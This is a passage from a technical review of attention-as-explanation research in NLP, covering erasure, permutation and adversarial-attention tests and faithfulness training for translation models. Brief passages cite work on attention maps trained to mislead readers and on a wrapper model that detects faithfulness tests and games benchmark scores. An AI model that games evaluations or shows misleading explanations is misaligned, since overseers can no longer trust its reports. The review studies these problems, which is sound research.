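When an encoder mixes information between words, a word can matter a great deal even if its own position gets almost no weight, as long as another position carries its information. The high correlation for the averaging encoder is therefore unsurprising, and Jain and Wallace expected it. It still helps identify this mixing as a likely source of the problem. They describe the averaging encoder's performance as comparable to the BiLSTM's on the classification tasks, but it was markedly worse at question answering.

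### Very different weights, nearly the same prediction

For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace began with the permutation test, and found many cases in which the output barely moved even though one word had originally held a large share of the attention. They then looked for the most different weights they could find. For each text, an optimiser searched for substitute weights $\tilde\alpha$ that solve

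$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ are the model's own weights. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often came close to the maximum possible divergence of 0.69.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01, with attention concentrated on "waste". They searched for alternative attention weights and found a set that concentrated on "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They conclude that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible.

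But "waste" may have been responsible in both cases, because the encoder may have carried its evidence to the position of "was". Confident predictions also make the search easier. In a two-class task, a score of −4.6 before the final $\sigma$ gives a probability of 0.01, and any lower score gives a probability between 0 and 0.01. Once the score is that low, substitute weights can lower it by any amount without changing the probability by more than the tolerance.

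Diabetes was an exception. When the model labelled a discharge summary as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find weights very different from the originals. Jain and Wallace think a few words indicate the diagnosis so clearly that the prediction drops when the model stops attending to them.

The correlation test does not show this. Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients is lower for diabetic patients (0.38) than for the others (0.47), even though the diabetic cases are the ones where the weights demonstrably matter. In texts of nearly 2,000 tokens, irrelevant words probably affect τ far more than the few decisive ones do, so a low τ is weaker evidence against attention than it seems.

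### Erasing attended items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention, the erasure test, which concerns only the hidden states. They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, which had five or ten possible values. Half of the models were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. The other half were flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith intervened only on each model's final attention layer.

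The first test erased one item at a time. Removing the most heavily weighted item nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. This is encouraging for attention, but even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the hierarchical recurrent models, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset.

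Redundancy between sentences probably explains part of this. Serrano and Smith were still surprised, because these models typically divide their attention among ten sentences or fewer.

The arithmetic of the erasure test allows for another reason. Erasing item $t$ and rescaling the other weights moves the context vector by

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(c - h_t).$$

A large weight therefore has little effect if $h_t$ is already close to the average. Mohankumar and colleagues later pursued this explanation.

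To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith also erased items cumulatively until the decision flipped. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

The attention ranking often did better than a random one, but in many cases it did clearly worse than the gradient ranking. In ten of the sixteen models whose encoders mixed information across words or sentences, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer items than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

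Gradients have an advantage in this comparison because they have a sign, which attention weights lack. A sentence can get a large attention weight and still count against the label the model chose, in which case erasing it would make the model more confident in that label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that under a looser definition, a high weight might mark influence towards any of the labels. Their stricter test is still fair for the usual reading of a heat map, where people take the highlighted words as the reasons for the label.

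Under every ranking, the label changed only late in the removal process. For some of the flat recurrent models, which attend over hundreds of words, at least half of the documents kept their label until nearly all the words had been removed. An explanation of several hundred words is not much use to a reader, even if it is correct.

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder was spreading the evidence from a few words across many hidden states, so they varied the encoder to test this. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word with at most two neighbours on either side, decisions in the flat models flipped much earlier. With no encoder, they flipped earlier still. The attention ranking was then about as good as the gradient ranking or better, although ranking by the product of attention and gradient often did better than either.

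Some of that change occurred because the models without an encoder were more fragile, as random erasures also flipped their decisions sooner. Comparing attention with gradients within the same model is more informative, and attention improves there too as the mixing decreases.

Less mixing also cost accuracy. These are the flat models' test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
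|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDb | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

The convolutional models look like a reasonable compromise, scoring 0.9 to 2.4 points below the recurrent ones. Removing the encoder lowered scores by 3.2 to 6.4 points.

### Whether the substitute weights were a fair test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing and did not re-examine them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) likewise says their criticism was aimed at the counterfactual attention experiments.

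Their first objection is that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A model learns those parameters together with its encoder and output layer, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would produce these weights, so it is doubtful whether the weights count as rival explanations of what a model did.

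The second objection is that attention may provide an explanation, but not the only one. A binary classifier reduces the 179 attention weights of an average IMDb review to one number, so some other combination of weights is bound to give the same result. That doesn't make the original explanation false.

Jain and Wallace concede that the attention module might be unlikely to produce their substitute weights, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations. In that case, they maintain that the model should highlight all of them, though they allow that others might accept an explanation that is merely sufficient.

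Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the classification datasets, with the same kind of LSTM. In the simplest test, they checked whether a model needs attention at all by fixing every attention weight in a text at the same value, retraining the model, and comparing F1 scores. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

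| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention adds less than one point of F1 on the last two datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests, arguing that attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. They kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace's most striking figure, a near-zero correlation of 0.08, comes from 20 Newsgroups, so it provides little evidence about models whose performance depends on attention.

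Still, a model trained on 20 Newsgroups produces heat maps that look as meaningful as any other model's, and nobody can tell from them that the attention weights are dispensable. By this argument, anyone who wants to use attention as an explanation would first have to train a version with uniform weights to check whether the learned weights are needed.

The second test measures how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed much the same on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients are weaker evidence against attention. This variation does not support attention either, unless the eight models really relied on different words.

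The third test checks whether the weights pick out useful words. It uses a classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared uniform weights, weights learned by the word-level classifier itself, and weights taken from the trained LSTM.

| Dataset | Uniform weights | Its own learned weights | Weights from the LSTM |
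|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The LSTM's weights gave the best results of the three on every dataset. On IMDb, the word-level classifier that borrowed them matched the full LSTM, which scored 0.902. Since the weights help a different model this much, they cannot be arbitrary.

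However, the test shows only that the highlighted words are good evidence for the label. It does not show that the weights are faithful, meaning that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM processed the whole text before assigning the weights, so the weights may pass some of its conclusions to the simpler model. For instance, the LSTM could give more weight to the favourable words in any review it has already classified as favourable.

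### A model trained to attend elsewhere

The fourth test repairs the experiment that Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticised. Instead of choosing substitute weights text by text, they trained a whole new model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different positions. For each text, the training loss is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

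where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart at the expense of matching predictions. The adversary has to find one set of parameters that works for every text, which leaves it far less freedom than the earlier search had.

The results for $\lambda = 0.001$ are the most instructive, because Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave those adversaries' weights to the word-level classifier.

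| Dataset | Original model, F1 | Adversary, F1 | JSD between their weights | Word-level F1 with the original's weights | Word-level F1 with the adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the adversary moved its attention most of the way to the maximum divergence of 0.69 and lost little or no accuracy. This supports Jain and Wallace's claim, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that attention is easy to manipulate in these cases. They add that the text-by-text search considerably exaggerated how easy it is, because at a given divergence the search changed the predictions much less than any trained adversary could. On the diabetes dataset, the adversary lost accuracy,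 and the loss would be hard to avoid on patients who have the disease, as the earlier experiments suggested.

The last column is the main evidence on the other side. The adversary for IMDb classifies reviews as well as the original, but a classifier given only the words does worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform weights (0.863). The same is true on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that attention learns something real about which words matter during ordinary training, and that an adversary cannot easily imitate it. Anaemia is the exception, which they attribute to imbalanced data and to the few telling words in each positive record, which left the adversary closer to the original weights.

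The adversary's LSTM may explain both halves of the table, because it can move the evidence into the hidden states at whichever positions it will weight. The model then keeps its accuracy even though the words at those positions are uninformative. If so, the weights would show fairly well which of the adversary's hidden states matter, but would be a bad guide to which words do.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) provide some evidence for this in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They grouped the hidden states by attention rank, so that all the most heavily weighted states in a dataset formed one group, and estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. They then compared the groups' order by information with the attention weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.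 When they trained adversaries with the same loss as Wiegreffe and Pinter, attention moved to other positions, but the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 because the informative hidden states were now at those positions too.

The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention in recurrent classifiers agrees poorly with other measures of importance, and nobody refuted that. They did not show that any model would produce the substitute weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights carry information about words on some tasks, and that whether they do varies between datasets. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist, and wrote that this should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised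 anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, calls the 2019 claim "refined rather than overturned".

The remaining disagreement was about definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that alternative weights are no objection if an explanation only has to be plausible, and that researchers should then ask people to judge the heat maps. They accept that demanding a unique set of weights makes sense if the explanation has to be faithful. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language summary of their paper, advises researchers to run the tests on their own task and model and draw their own conclusions.

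For attention weights to show which inputs matter, developers must also train the model honestly. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can train attention maps to mislead the people who read them.

### Weights are more informative when the encoder mixes less

Jain and Wallace found, as did Serrano and Smith, that attention tracks importance better when each hidden state stays close to its own word. Nobody disputed this finding, and later researchers used it the most. If hidden states don't mix information from different words, each attention weight applies to a single word, and erasing the weight is the same as deleting that word from the text.

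Wiegreffe and Pinter's results show roughly how much performance is lost by replacing the LSTM with an averaging encoder, since their word-level classifier with its own learned weights has essentially that design. Its F1 was lower than the LSTM's by 0.014 on both SST and IMDb, 0.018 on anaemia and 0.076 on diabetes. The loss is small for sentiment and substantial for diabetes. It would be larger still for question answering, where word order matters more. Much of the later work is therefore an attempt to keep the recurrent encoder while limiting the harm it does to the explanation.

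The finding applies to words and does not carry over to hidden states. Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of encoder and three kinds of attention. A BiLSTM with additive attention did best, with an average correlation of 0.92 with the information in the hidden states, against 0.88 for a convolutional encoder with the same attention. Encoders that looked at each word separately did particularly badly on question answering and inference. The choice of scoring function made a bigger difference than the choice of encoder. Averaged over all encoders, additive attention reached 0.80 and the scaled dot product 0.45.

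This seems to conflict with Serrano and Smith, who also examined hidden states and found that attention ranked their importance poorly in recurrent models. But the two studies measured different things, and a hidden state can reveal a lot about the output without being necessary for it. If a BiLSTM copies the same evidence to fifty positions, all fifty are informative, but the model can do without any one of them. Wen and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, so a high correlation does not guarantee that attention explains any single prediction well. They also found that the ranking becomes unreliable when the weights are nearly equal.

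Researchers still use the erasure test. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, apply it to a model that forecasts irregularly timed measurements, such as those from patients in intensive care. The model's attention weights fall on variables like sodium or heart rate instead of words. On a dataset with 37 such variables, its mean squared error was 0.00226, slightly lower than the best competing model's 0.00232. When they erased the three most heavily weighted variables for each prediction and rescaled the rest, the error rose by 0.0417, to almost twenty times its original value. Erasing the three with the least weight changed the error by about 0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

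The design fits the lesson of the 2019 dispute because each weight multiplies a vector that contains information about only one variable. The test is fairly lenient, since variables with almost no weight could hardly have affected the result. Joshi and Hauskrecht also did not compare attention with a random or gradient-based ranking, and attention fell short in that comparison for Serrano and Smith.

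The weights also account for only part of the forecast. The model starts from the variable's last reading and uses attention to compute an adjustment. For one patient, the last reading of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was 8.89, and the model predicted 9.34. Attention produced only the 0.45 increase. The readings also do not influence the weights, which the model computes from learned parameters, the time since each measurement, and whether it has enough earlier measurements of the variable. An alarming result would therefore get the same attention as a normal one taken at the same moment.

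## Moradi and colleagues: making a translation model depend on its attention

A text classifier chooses from only a few labels, so its prediction can easily stay the same when the attention weights change. A translation system chooses each word from tens of thousands, so its choice should be more likely to change. But it can also use the words it has already produced, and these sometimes determine the next word by themselves. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often a translated word stays the same when its attention weights change. By 2021 they had a training method that makes this happen much less often.

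### Three ways to alter the weights

The 2019 system was an LSTM that translated German into English, with a bidirectional encoder and one set of attention weights per output word. For each output word, Moradi and colleagues swapped in different attention weights and checked whether the system still produced the same word. They restored the original weights before moving on, so a change at one word could not affect later words.

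They altered the weights in three main ways. The table shows each applied to the invented weights from the earlier example, where the system is translating "sie kommt morgen an" and is about to produce "arrives".

| German word | Original weight | Top weight removed | All equal | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sie | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| kommt | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| morgen | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
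| an | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Removing the largest weight is the erasure test applied to one position. Shuffling is the permutation test, with the condition that a different position must end up with the largest weight. After either change, someone reading the heat map would infer a different reason for the word. Moradi and colleagues argue that if the system still produces the same word, the original heat map did not justify that word.

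In one example from Moradi and colleagues, the system puts most of its attention on "verfügbar" when it produces "accessible". They took all the weight off "verfügbar" and gave most of it to "alle" ("everyone"), and the system still produced "accessible".

They also tried alterations to test how sensitive the system was, which were not meant as rival explanations. They report results separately for content words and function words. Function words have little meaning of their own ("the", "of") and here include punctuation.

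| Change to the weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Top weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| Only the top position kept | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |
| All weight on the encoder's last state | 20% | 2% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

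Since function words make up about two thirds of the output, roughly half of all the words stayed the same under at least one of the three main alterations. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain the system's decisions. They add that the true figures could be higher, because they tried only a few of the possible weightings.

For content words, though, all three alterations changed the output in about four in five cases, and the top position alone was enough to preserve 83%, so I would not call this a bad result for attention. Many of the content words that stayed the same despite the alterations often complete a stock phrase. "Bit" stayed the same in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "states" in 73%, presumably because "a little", "of" and "united" had come just before.

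### The end of the sentence

A translation system stops by producing a special end-of-sentence token. In 94% of this token's 6,748 occurrences, the system still produced it under at least one of the three alterations. Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention weights to find out why a system stopped too early and left part of the source untranslated. They cite earlier research finding that some hidden units track the length of the translation, and they suggest that a signal from these units ends the sentence.

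Their other results complicate that explanation. When they set every weight to zero, so that the decoder received nothing from the source, the only words to survive were commas. The end-of-sentence token never survived in that test, but it did 99% of the time when all the weight went to the encoder's last hidden state. It seems that the system needs some input from the source to stop, but that many different mixtures of hidden states will do. A heat map shows which positions have the most weight, but for this token that hardly matters.

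Moradi and colleagues say the commas survived because the decoder is very good at predicting them. Commas make up about 9% of the function words in the output, and 9% of the function words survived, so nearly every comma must have survived. That would also happen, for a less interesting reason, if the system produced a comma every time it was given an empty context vector, which is unlike anything in its training.

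### From a test to a training loss

Moradi and colleagues based their 2021 method on the same three alterations. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2020) had reported the same method and main results in a shorter version of the paper, *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*.

They begin by turning the tests into a score for the whole system:

$$F = \frac{\text{output tokens that change under every test}}{\text{all output tokens}}.$$

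In the shuffling test, Moradi and colleagues now shuffle repeatedly until the output changes, which makes it the easiest of the three tests to pass. The ordinary German-English system scored 76% on content words and 32% on function words, much as one would expect from the 2019 results.

One word that lowers the score is "century" in a translation from Czech, "it's Moore's law for the last century". The system attends to "sto" ("hundred") when it produces "century", but it still produces "century" when "sto" gets no attention. The decoder may have guessed the word from "for the last", or the encoder may have carried information about "sto" into the hidden states of its neighbours, "posledních" ("last") and "let" ("years"), which still received some attention. Moradi and colleagues concentrate on the decoder.

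The score cannot serve directly as a training objective. It counts words that either change or don't, and gradient training needs a quantity that varies smoothly. So they use the probability of the original word instead:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \sum_k \lambda_k \log p(\hat y \mid x, \alpha'_k).$$

The first term is the ordinary translation loss, where $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ the reference translation. In the second term, $\hat y$ is the word the system predicts with its unaltered attention weights, and $\alpha'_k$ are the weights after alteration $k$. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes down the probability of $\hat y$ when the weights are altered. In the combined version, $\lambda_k$ is 0.5 for removing the largest weight, 0.375 for making the weights equal and 0.125 for shuffling them.

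Suppose that "century" has a probability of 0.60 with the top weight removed, 0.50 with equal weights and 0.20 with shuffled ones. The second term is then 0.5 ln 0.60 + 0.375 ln 0.50 + 0.125 ln 0.20 = −0.72. If training lowers all three probabilities to 0.10, the term falls to −2.30. This helps only if the system can still give the right word a high probability under its own weights.

The second term uses the system's own choice, so it also applies to mistranslated words. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that an explanation be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. The method also doesn't need word alignments, which the attention penalties of 2016 did.

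Training went poorly in the first attempts. A penalty on the wrong weights helps little when the system hasn't yet learned to give correct translations a reasonable probability. Moradi and colleagues therefore trained with the ordinary loss first and then fine-tuned with the new one.

The logarithm caused another problem because it falls without limit as the probability of the original word approaches zero. The system could keep lowering its loss by making an unlikely word even less likely, at the expense of translation. Moradi and colleagues found that a small probability was enough, so they clipped this part of the loss at 2.5 per output token. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a probability of about 0.08.

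### The output changed more often, especially for function words

Moradi and colleagues fine-tuned a German-English and a Czech-English system. From each run they picked the checkpoint with the highest faithfulness score among those within 0.5 BLEU of the best validation result. The table gives the share of words that changed under all three tests.

| Words | Czech-English, ordinary | Czech-English, fine-tuned | German-English, ordinary | German-English, fine-tuned |
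|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 78% | 89% | 76% | 89% |
| Function words | 33% | 82% | 32% | 86% |

The gain is much larger for function words, which started much lower. Moradi and colleagues explain that the ordinary decoder produces these words mostly from the translation so far, and that the new loss makes the decoder depend more on attention.

Fine-tuning makes the system rely on the source even for function words such as "the", which may not be desirable. After "one of", for example, "the" can be predicted with little help from the German sentence, so a heat map that shows little reliance on the source would be a fair description. Moradi and colleagues note that developers could leave function words out of the penalty, but they think attending to the source may help with long-range dependencies.

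They also break the scores down by part of speech. For German-English, punctuation rose from 19% to 70%, particles from 13% to 63%, verbs from 47% to 80% and nouns from 63% to 87%, while numerals rose only from 84% to 86%. Ghader and Monz found attention closest to the word alignments for numerals, adjectives and nouns. Numerals and adjectives also had the highest scores in the ordinary system here, but nouns scored slightly below adverbs.

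The part-of-speech figures for the fine-tuned system must come from a different checkpoint than the main results, or at least from a different count. No class scores above 87% and most score well below that, so they can't average to the main results of 86% for function words and 89% for content words. The pattern is probably sound, but the size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the main table.

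### Better translations, and sharper weights that did not help

Translation quality went up slightly, though the aim was to keep it the same. Moradi and colleagues trained three more models with each objective, giving the ordinary ones extra training steps to make the comparison fair. Average BLEU rose from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech-English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German-English. Both differences were statistically significant.

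They give two possible reasons. The new loss may act as a regulariser, which stops the decoder from relying too much on the English it has already written. Or the system may learn better translations because the source has to support each word.

Their examples fit the first reason well. For a German phrase meaning "hundreds of miles away in the north", the ordinary system wrote "hundreds of miles away from north america", apparently finishing a familiar English phrase. The fine-tuned system stopped at "north". For "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here"), the ordinary system wrote "it's all right". Altering the attention weights did not change the ordinary system's output in these cases. But Moradi and colleagues picked the examples by hand and did not test the two reasons separately. The reasons may also be the same, since a decoder that relies less on its own English has to take more from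 the source.

A simpler idea is to sharpen the attention weights so that one source position clearly dominates. Moradi and colleagues tried this by adding the weights' entropy to the ordinary loss. With this penalty, normalised entropy, which is 0 when one position has all the weight and 1 when the weights are equal, fell from 0.23 to 0.11 for Czech-English and from 0.29 to 0.14 for German-English.

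The faithfulness score for Czech-English content words fell from 78% to 73%, and the other three scores changed by at most one percentage point. The systems trained with the faithfulness loss had slightly more spread-out attention than the ordinary ones, with entropies of 0.27 and 0.32.

This is a little surprising, because removing a larger weight should disturb the context vector more if the hidden states stay the same. Moradi and colleagues conclude that sharper weights change the context vector without making the decoder depend on it any more. A heat map with a single bright square looks more decisive, but it can be just as irrelevant to the output. (Whether sparse attention makes explanations clearer is a question for a later section.)

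### Training on the test

The obvious objection is that Moradi and colleagues score the system on the same alterations they trained it to react to. They answer this in part by training on one alteration and testing on the others. These are the shares of Czech-English function words that changed:

| Trained on | Top weight removed | All equal | Shuffled | Every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 46% | 48% | 64% | 33% |
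| Top weight removed | 84% | 87% | 95% | 74% |
| All equal | 56% | 98% | 91% | 54% |
| Shuffled | 74% | 97% | 98% | 71% |
| All three | 83% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

Training with the top weight removed carries over well to the other two tests, but training with equal weights carries over much less well to removal. The figure for function words rises only from 46% to 56%, and the figure for content words from 83% to 84%. For German-English, the content-word figure did not improve. Equal weights always produce the plain average of the hidden states, and the decoder may learn to react to that average without depending any more on the position that had the most weight.

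Models can exploit tests in this way. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a film review classifier in a second model that detects when someone has removed words from the text and then outputs whatever confidence gives the best faithfulness score. The comprehensiveness of the attention explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations on ordinary reviews stayed the same. For randomly chosen explanations, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65. The translation systems' loss does reward a decoder for recognising a tampered context vector and dropping its first choice, though nothing suggests that these systems learned anything as crude as this wrapper.

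The score also counts any change in output as a success, so a system that produced nonsense whenever its weights were altered would score 100%. None of the three tests checks that the output stays the same when it should. Moradi and colleagues ran a suitable check in 2019, when they kept the top weight, spread the rest evenly, and found that 86% of the ordinary system's words stayed the same. A similar result for the fine-tuned system would show that its new sensitivity is specific to the position that the heat map highlights, but they do not report this check for it.

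Recent work on language models suggests that the check matters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do well on one of four tests that alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer, then scored them on the other three. Those other scores improved in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. A model does well on three of the tests by changing its answer, and on the fourth, which paraphrases the reasoning, by keeping it. Training models to react to an inserted mistake made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases.

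A bigger reaction doesn't always mean greater faithfulness either. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two language models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and the second's in 54%. But when they blocked the answer from attending to the reasoning, the first model's answers shifted less.

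Altered weights may also disrupt a model just because they are unfamiliar. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares two versions of a Gemma language model on news texts. Setting attention to zero for selected words put between 51% and 79% of the texts outside the normal range for the version trained to follow general instructions, but at most 5% for the version fine-tuned on the task. Some of the changes Moradi and colleagues count in their ordinary systems could be disruption of this kind.

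One way around this is to make the test familiar to the model during training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on texts with some words hidden, without losing accuracy on complete texts. Those models learn to predict as well as they can from the remaining words, so a worse prediction indicates that the hidden words mattered. Moradi and colleagues also include the test in training, but they train the system to change its answer, which makes a changed answer harder to interpret.

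### Learned alterations and a check against known evidence

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to microscope slides of tissue. A classifier divides each slide into thousands of small patches and uses attention to combine them into one diagnosis. Chraki and colleagues add a second set of learned attention weights, which must stay close to the main ones while weakening the evidence for the correct diagnosis. The alteration is therefore small and fitted to the slide, whereas removing or shuffling weights follows a fixed rule.

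They also checked the weights against evidence they knew to be relevant, using sets of handwritten digits whose labels followed a simple rule. In one task, the label depended on whether the set contained two consecutive digits. Attention became better at picking out the relevant images, with average precision rising from 76.9 to 85.7 out of 100. But the classifier also became much more accurate, which could explain the improvement. In another task, where the label depended on the presence of an 8, a 9 or both, the ordinary classifier was already nearly perfect, and average precision stayed at 86.8.

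In that second task, the new weights did help find evidence against the label, because the extra set points to it directly. On real slides, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. A transformer classifier for detecting cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes classified the slides almost perfectly, but its attention remained a poor guide to where the tumour was. Average precision rose only from 28.2 to 32.6.

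Other vision researchers use similar losses to improve accuracy. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) compares random, uniform, reversed and shuffled attention for this purpose. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (2026), Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues use random weights in a system that recognises emotions in faces. Adding the loss raised the system's combined score from 0.86 to 0.90 with one image encoder and from 1.13 to 1.16 with another, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. They did not test whether the weights explained the predictions any better.

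### The fine-tuned system is a different system

Fine-tuning changes what the decoder relies on, so the new heat maps show what the new system relies on. If an ordinary system mistranslates a contract, nobody can find out why by examining a fine-tuned copy, even if the copy makes the same mistake. Hsia and colleagues make the same point about tests that retrain a model before evaluating its explanations. The method is useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the fine-tuned system. Given the BLEU scores, doing so would not have reduced translation quality.

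Even then, the weights apply to hidden states. All three alterations leave the encoder unchanged, so a high score shows that the decoder depends on the state at "sto", but not that this state depends mainly on the word "sto". The new loss could even lead the encoder to gather information at whichever position gets the most attention, as the adversaries that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained may have done.

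Moradi and colleagues tested only recurrent systems with one set of attention weights per word, because the heads of a transformer may differ in faithfulness, which makes an overall score hard to define. They also expected attention to be less faithful in larger models, since a stronger decoder is better at guessing the next word without the source sentence.

Transformers raise a further difficulty for the test that removes the top weight. Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the vectors that a translation transformer averages, and found that the one for the end-of-sentence token had a length close to zero in every head. In some training runs, the final full stop had the near-zero vector instead. Attending to such a token adds almost nothing to the output, so it can reduce the influence of the source. If the test removes that weight and the word stays the same, the score counts this as a failure,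 even though the heat map correctly showed that the source had little to do with that word.

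## Mohankumar and colleagues: making hidden states differ so that weights matter

Moradi and colleagues penalised a translation system when its output did not respond to changes in its attention weights. In 2020, Mohankumar and colleagues tried to make the weights matter in text classifiers and question-answering models by changing the hidden states that the weights average. They reasoned that if all the hidden states of a text point in nearly the same direction, every weighted average of them does too, so the model gives much the same answer whatever the weights are.

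### Hidden states in a cone

Conicity measures how closely a set of hidden states lines up. It is the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of them all:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones.

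Suppose a text has two words, with attention weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the output layer computes $\sigma(c_1 - c_2)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two numbers in the context vector. Somebody then swaps the weights.

| Hidden states | Conicity | Output with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Output with weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.995 | 0.715 | 0.746 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.707 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

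With the first pair of states, the swap moves the context vector only from (1, 0.08) to (1, −0.08). The heat map now highlights the other word, but the prediction barely changes. With the second pair, the swap reverses the decision.

Mohankumar and colleagues trained a one-directional LSTM with additive attention on 12 datasets. One of these, bAbI, consists of questions about short artificial stories and has three tasks of increasing difficulty, so there are 14 sets of results. The average conicity of the hidden states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

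The random figures vary so much because conicity depends on the length of the text. The conicity of $n$ equally long vectors at right angles to each other is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two vectors, 0.23 for the 19 tokens of an average SST sentence, and 0.02 for a 2,000-token discharge summary. A conicity of 0.61 is therefore far more unusual for the diabetes records (random figure 0.02) than 0.68 is for SST (random figure 0.25).

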